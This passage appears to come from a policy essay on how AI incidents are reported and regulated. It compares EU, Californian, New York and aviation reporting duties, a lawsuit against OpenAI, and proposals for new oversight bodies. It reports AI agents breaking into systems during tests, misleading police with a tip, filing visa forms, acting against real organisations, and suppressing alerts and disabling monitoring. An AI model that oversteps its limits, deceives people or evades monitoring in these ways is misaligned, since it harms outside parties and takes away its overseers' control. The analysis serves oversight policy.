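The 72 days are harder to fix. Anthropic had begun reviewing old test records in July, starting with the hacking tests and reaching lower-risk tests like this one last. Even in the urgent part of the search, a scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a break-in from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across the missing records in August while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and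 an automatic filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. That search found no further cases as serious as the break-ins, and Anthropic published the result 19 days before it found the police tip.

The tip was one of several such cases. Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, according to press reports that Novaknown cites, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds and judges their real-world impact minimal. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable, but it gives the owner of a similar website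 little information to act on.

### Reporting duties as they now stand

| Scheme | Who reports to whom | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system, to a national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | The developer of one of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | The same, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Since August 2025, for companies that signed it |
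| California's SB 53 | The developer of a very large model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A large developer, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| EU aviation occurrence reporting | A pilot, engineer or controller to an employer, and the employer to the aviation authority | 72 hours for each step | Since November 2015 |

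Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their life, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date and lists no different date for either article. However, the rules for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. Until then, the two articles have almost nothing to apply to, because they cover only high-risk systems.

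Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

A new ability that has harmed nobody is not a "serious incident" under Article 73. The definition requires a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Once the high-risk rules apply, the Act also requires a provider to investigate and inform the authorities when it learns that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if nothing has happened yet. A bank or hospital that uses the system must report such a risk to the provider and the authority, and stop using the system. These duties depend on someone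 recognising the ability as a risk, and the nurse's early alarm could easily look like an improvement.

The EU code of practice comes closest to covering unplanned capabilities. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each model's most serious risks and explain why those risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe the explanation no longer holds, for example because the model's capabilities have changed materially. If a company discovered after release that its model could write working exploits, it would probably have to tell the AI Office before anyone used one. It would not have to report a newly discovered ability to read X-rays, because the code concerns large-scale risks such as major cyberattacks. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Developers of these models must report serious incidents under the AI Act even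 if they did not sign the code.

California's SB 53 is narrower. Developers must report harm from a catastrophe, and they must report theft of a model or loss of control over it if someone dies or is injured. The only event they must report even when it causes no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They do not have to report this if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and these summaries might mention a new hacking ability.

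New York's legislature first passed a broader rule. Under the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, a model acting without a user's request counted as a reportable incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of serious harm. The governor signed the bill after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. New York kept the shorter deadline, however, and put the new office inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers, so a report about a model could reach a financial supervisor within the same department.

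In aviation, by contrast, an event can be reportable even if it causes no harm. An occurrence is anything that endangers an aircraft or could do so if nobody corrects it. If an autopilot began a manoeuvre that its makers had never described, the crew would have good reason to report it even if the flight landed safely. The report would reach the authority, which can ground the aircraft, within about six days. The rules also limit an employer's power to punish staff who report honest mistakes.

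### Whether these duties would have covered the police tip

None of the AI laws in the table would have required Anthropic to report the tip, though it told the police voluntarily. Nobody died or was hurt. The deception clause in SB 53 did not apply because the model misled the police, not its developer. The EU rules did not apply because the model was running in Anthropic's own test, not as part of a high-risk product on the EU market. The New York law had not yet taken effect.

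A 72-hour limit like aviation's would have required Anthropic to warn the police by 1 October, six days sooner than it did. It would not have shortened the first 72 days, because a reporting deadline starts only when somebody becomes aware of the event. For the January break-in, even California's 24-hour deadline would not have started until August, seven months after the event.

To shorten that delay, a law would have to require developers to check their agents' records within a set time. Article 72 imposes roughly this kind of duty, but only for products in use. The police tip, the visa applications and the break-ins of July 2026 all came from tests or internal work, both of which most product laws leave to the developer.

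### Bodies that test models

The UK's AISI has tested many of the leading models, some before release and some after. It is part of a government department, not a regulator. Companies give it access by agreement, and it cannot stop a release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, also works through agreements with developers. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand access to a general-purpose model to test it, and the European Commission can restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine the developer.

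AISI's own incident shows that such a body can report publicly and change its practices without legal powers. On 4 August, it published a report on the agents that had acted against real people and organisations during its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, together with an independent report. Both organisations gave detailed accounts, although they had reasons to be embarrassed. AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking tests.

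The findings then have to reach sector regulators. AISI publishes many of its results, and officials can talk to each other privately, though outsiders can't tell how often they do or what comes of it. Regulators also have to work out what a published score means for their own sector. When a model takes over AISI's simulated power plant, a water regulator needs to know which of its companies use similar equipment, whether their defences would hold, and whether AISI tested the version of the model that people are using.

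### What sector supervisors can see

Even a clear warning about a model is of limited use to a supervisor who doesn't know which firms depend on that model. A 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% were using AI. About a third of the uses came from outside suppliers, and 46% of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. When firms named their model suppliers, the three most common accounted for 44% of the mentions.

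These figures are two years old, and the share of firms using AI has probably risen since. Surveys can show that many banks rent models from the same few companies, but even a recent survey can't show that one of those companies has just replaced a model. Surveys also miss some uses of AI, because staff use personal accounts or suppliers add AI features to software the bank already has.

EU financial firms must already keep a register of their technology contracts and report major technology incidents, giving first notice within 24 hours of discovering them. The register and reports would help a supervisor trace the effects of a failed update. They would help less if an AI assistant had begun to give investment advice unnoticed, since the service would not have failed and the contract would not have changed. A supervisor could ask banks to add the name and version of each underlying model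 to the register. This would take little work, but the entries would be only as accurate as the information banks get from their suppliers.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Even if nobody has to report a problem, an authority can still go to court once it becomes public. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security at the company.

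California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of losing control over agents during tests, but made only 27 of them public.

Leaving more than 50 incidents unreported may be entirely legal under SB 53, which requires companies to report loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It could still count against OpenAI under the law on unfair practices if the company's public statements misled customers about its safety. The suit therefore tests whether a company may keep quiet about incidents it has no specific duty to report.

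OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson on the technical and independent reports the company has published since July. The incidents at Anthropic partly support this reply. But other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, and the court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

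The penalty for unfair practices is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. With two defendants and 80 incidents, counted as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. It could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates. A court order of that kind could matter more than the money, but it would come long after the attack.

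The complaint also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone reports that Bonta cites an October report in which the company said its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This may lead some lawyers to advise other companies to publish less.

### Proposals for new institutions

Of the proposals, near-miss reporting applies most directly to surprises that cause no harm. Suppose a fault in an AI assistant appears in one of every 10,000 cases and injures the patient in one of every 100 of those. A hospital with 10,000 cases a year would see the fault about once a year and an injury about once a century, so its staff would probably treat each appearance as an oddity. If 100 such hospitals reported every appearance to one place, analysts would see about 100 a year, including about one that injured a patient.

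The main difficulty is getting companies to report honestly, because describing a near miss gives prosecutors and competitors material to use. In US aviation, NASA collects voluntary reports and removes the names before the aviation regulator sees them. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. AI companies could get similar protection, but it would have to exclude recklessness. Otherwise, a company could avoid a penalty for a foreseeable disaster by reporting it promptly. Regulators also need to define near misses narrowly, because agents produce millions of records and useful reports will otherwise be hard to find among trivial ones.

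Shared testing centres would let several regulators use one team of specialists. A nuclear regulator, a medical regulator and a bank supervisor may all have to deal with the same language model, and few regulators can hire people who know how to elicit its abilities. A centre could also keep its test questions secret and reuse them after every update to the model. However, its results would describe only the model, not the whole system a hospital or bank builds around it, and a mistake at the centre would mislead every regulator that relied on it. AISI discovered that the tests themselves can also be dangerous.

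Some people would go further and create a single AI regulator for all sectors. Nurses, bank clerks and model developers would then have one place to send reports, and the regulator could connect a strange result in a hospital with a similar one in a bank. But its staff would be poor judges of what the result meant, because someone who understands language models may not know whether an early alarm in intensive care is useful or dangerous. The UK government decided in 2023, largely for this reason, to leave AI to existing regulators. In the EU, financial supervisors generally enforce the AI Act's high-risk rules for banks, while the AI Office oversees the underlying general-purpose models. The EU's division seems better, provided that the supervisors and the AI Office exchange reports.

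Licences are the most demanding option. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2023 that the US government license models above a certain level of capability. A licence reverses the usual burden, because the developer has to satisfy the regulator before release. The regulator can also suspend the licence afterwards without waiting for a court. These controls are a serious advantage when a model can hack into banks.

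Critics object that licences protect large companies from smaller competitors, and that a national licence does little about an open model that anyone can download from abroad. A developer's application would also leave out unplanned capabilities. A licence required only before a model is sold would not have covered the OpenAI break-in, which happened during a test. A licence could have prevented it only if it covered testing, with conditions on internet access, monitoring and how quickly the company reads its logs.
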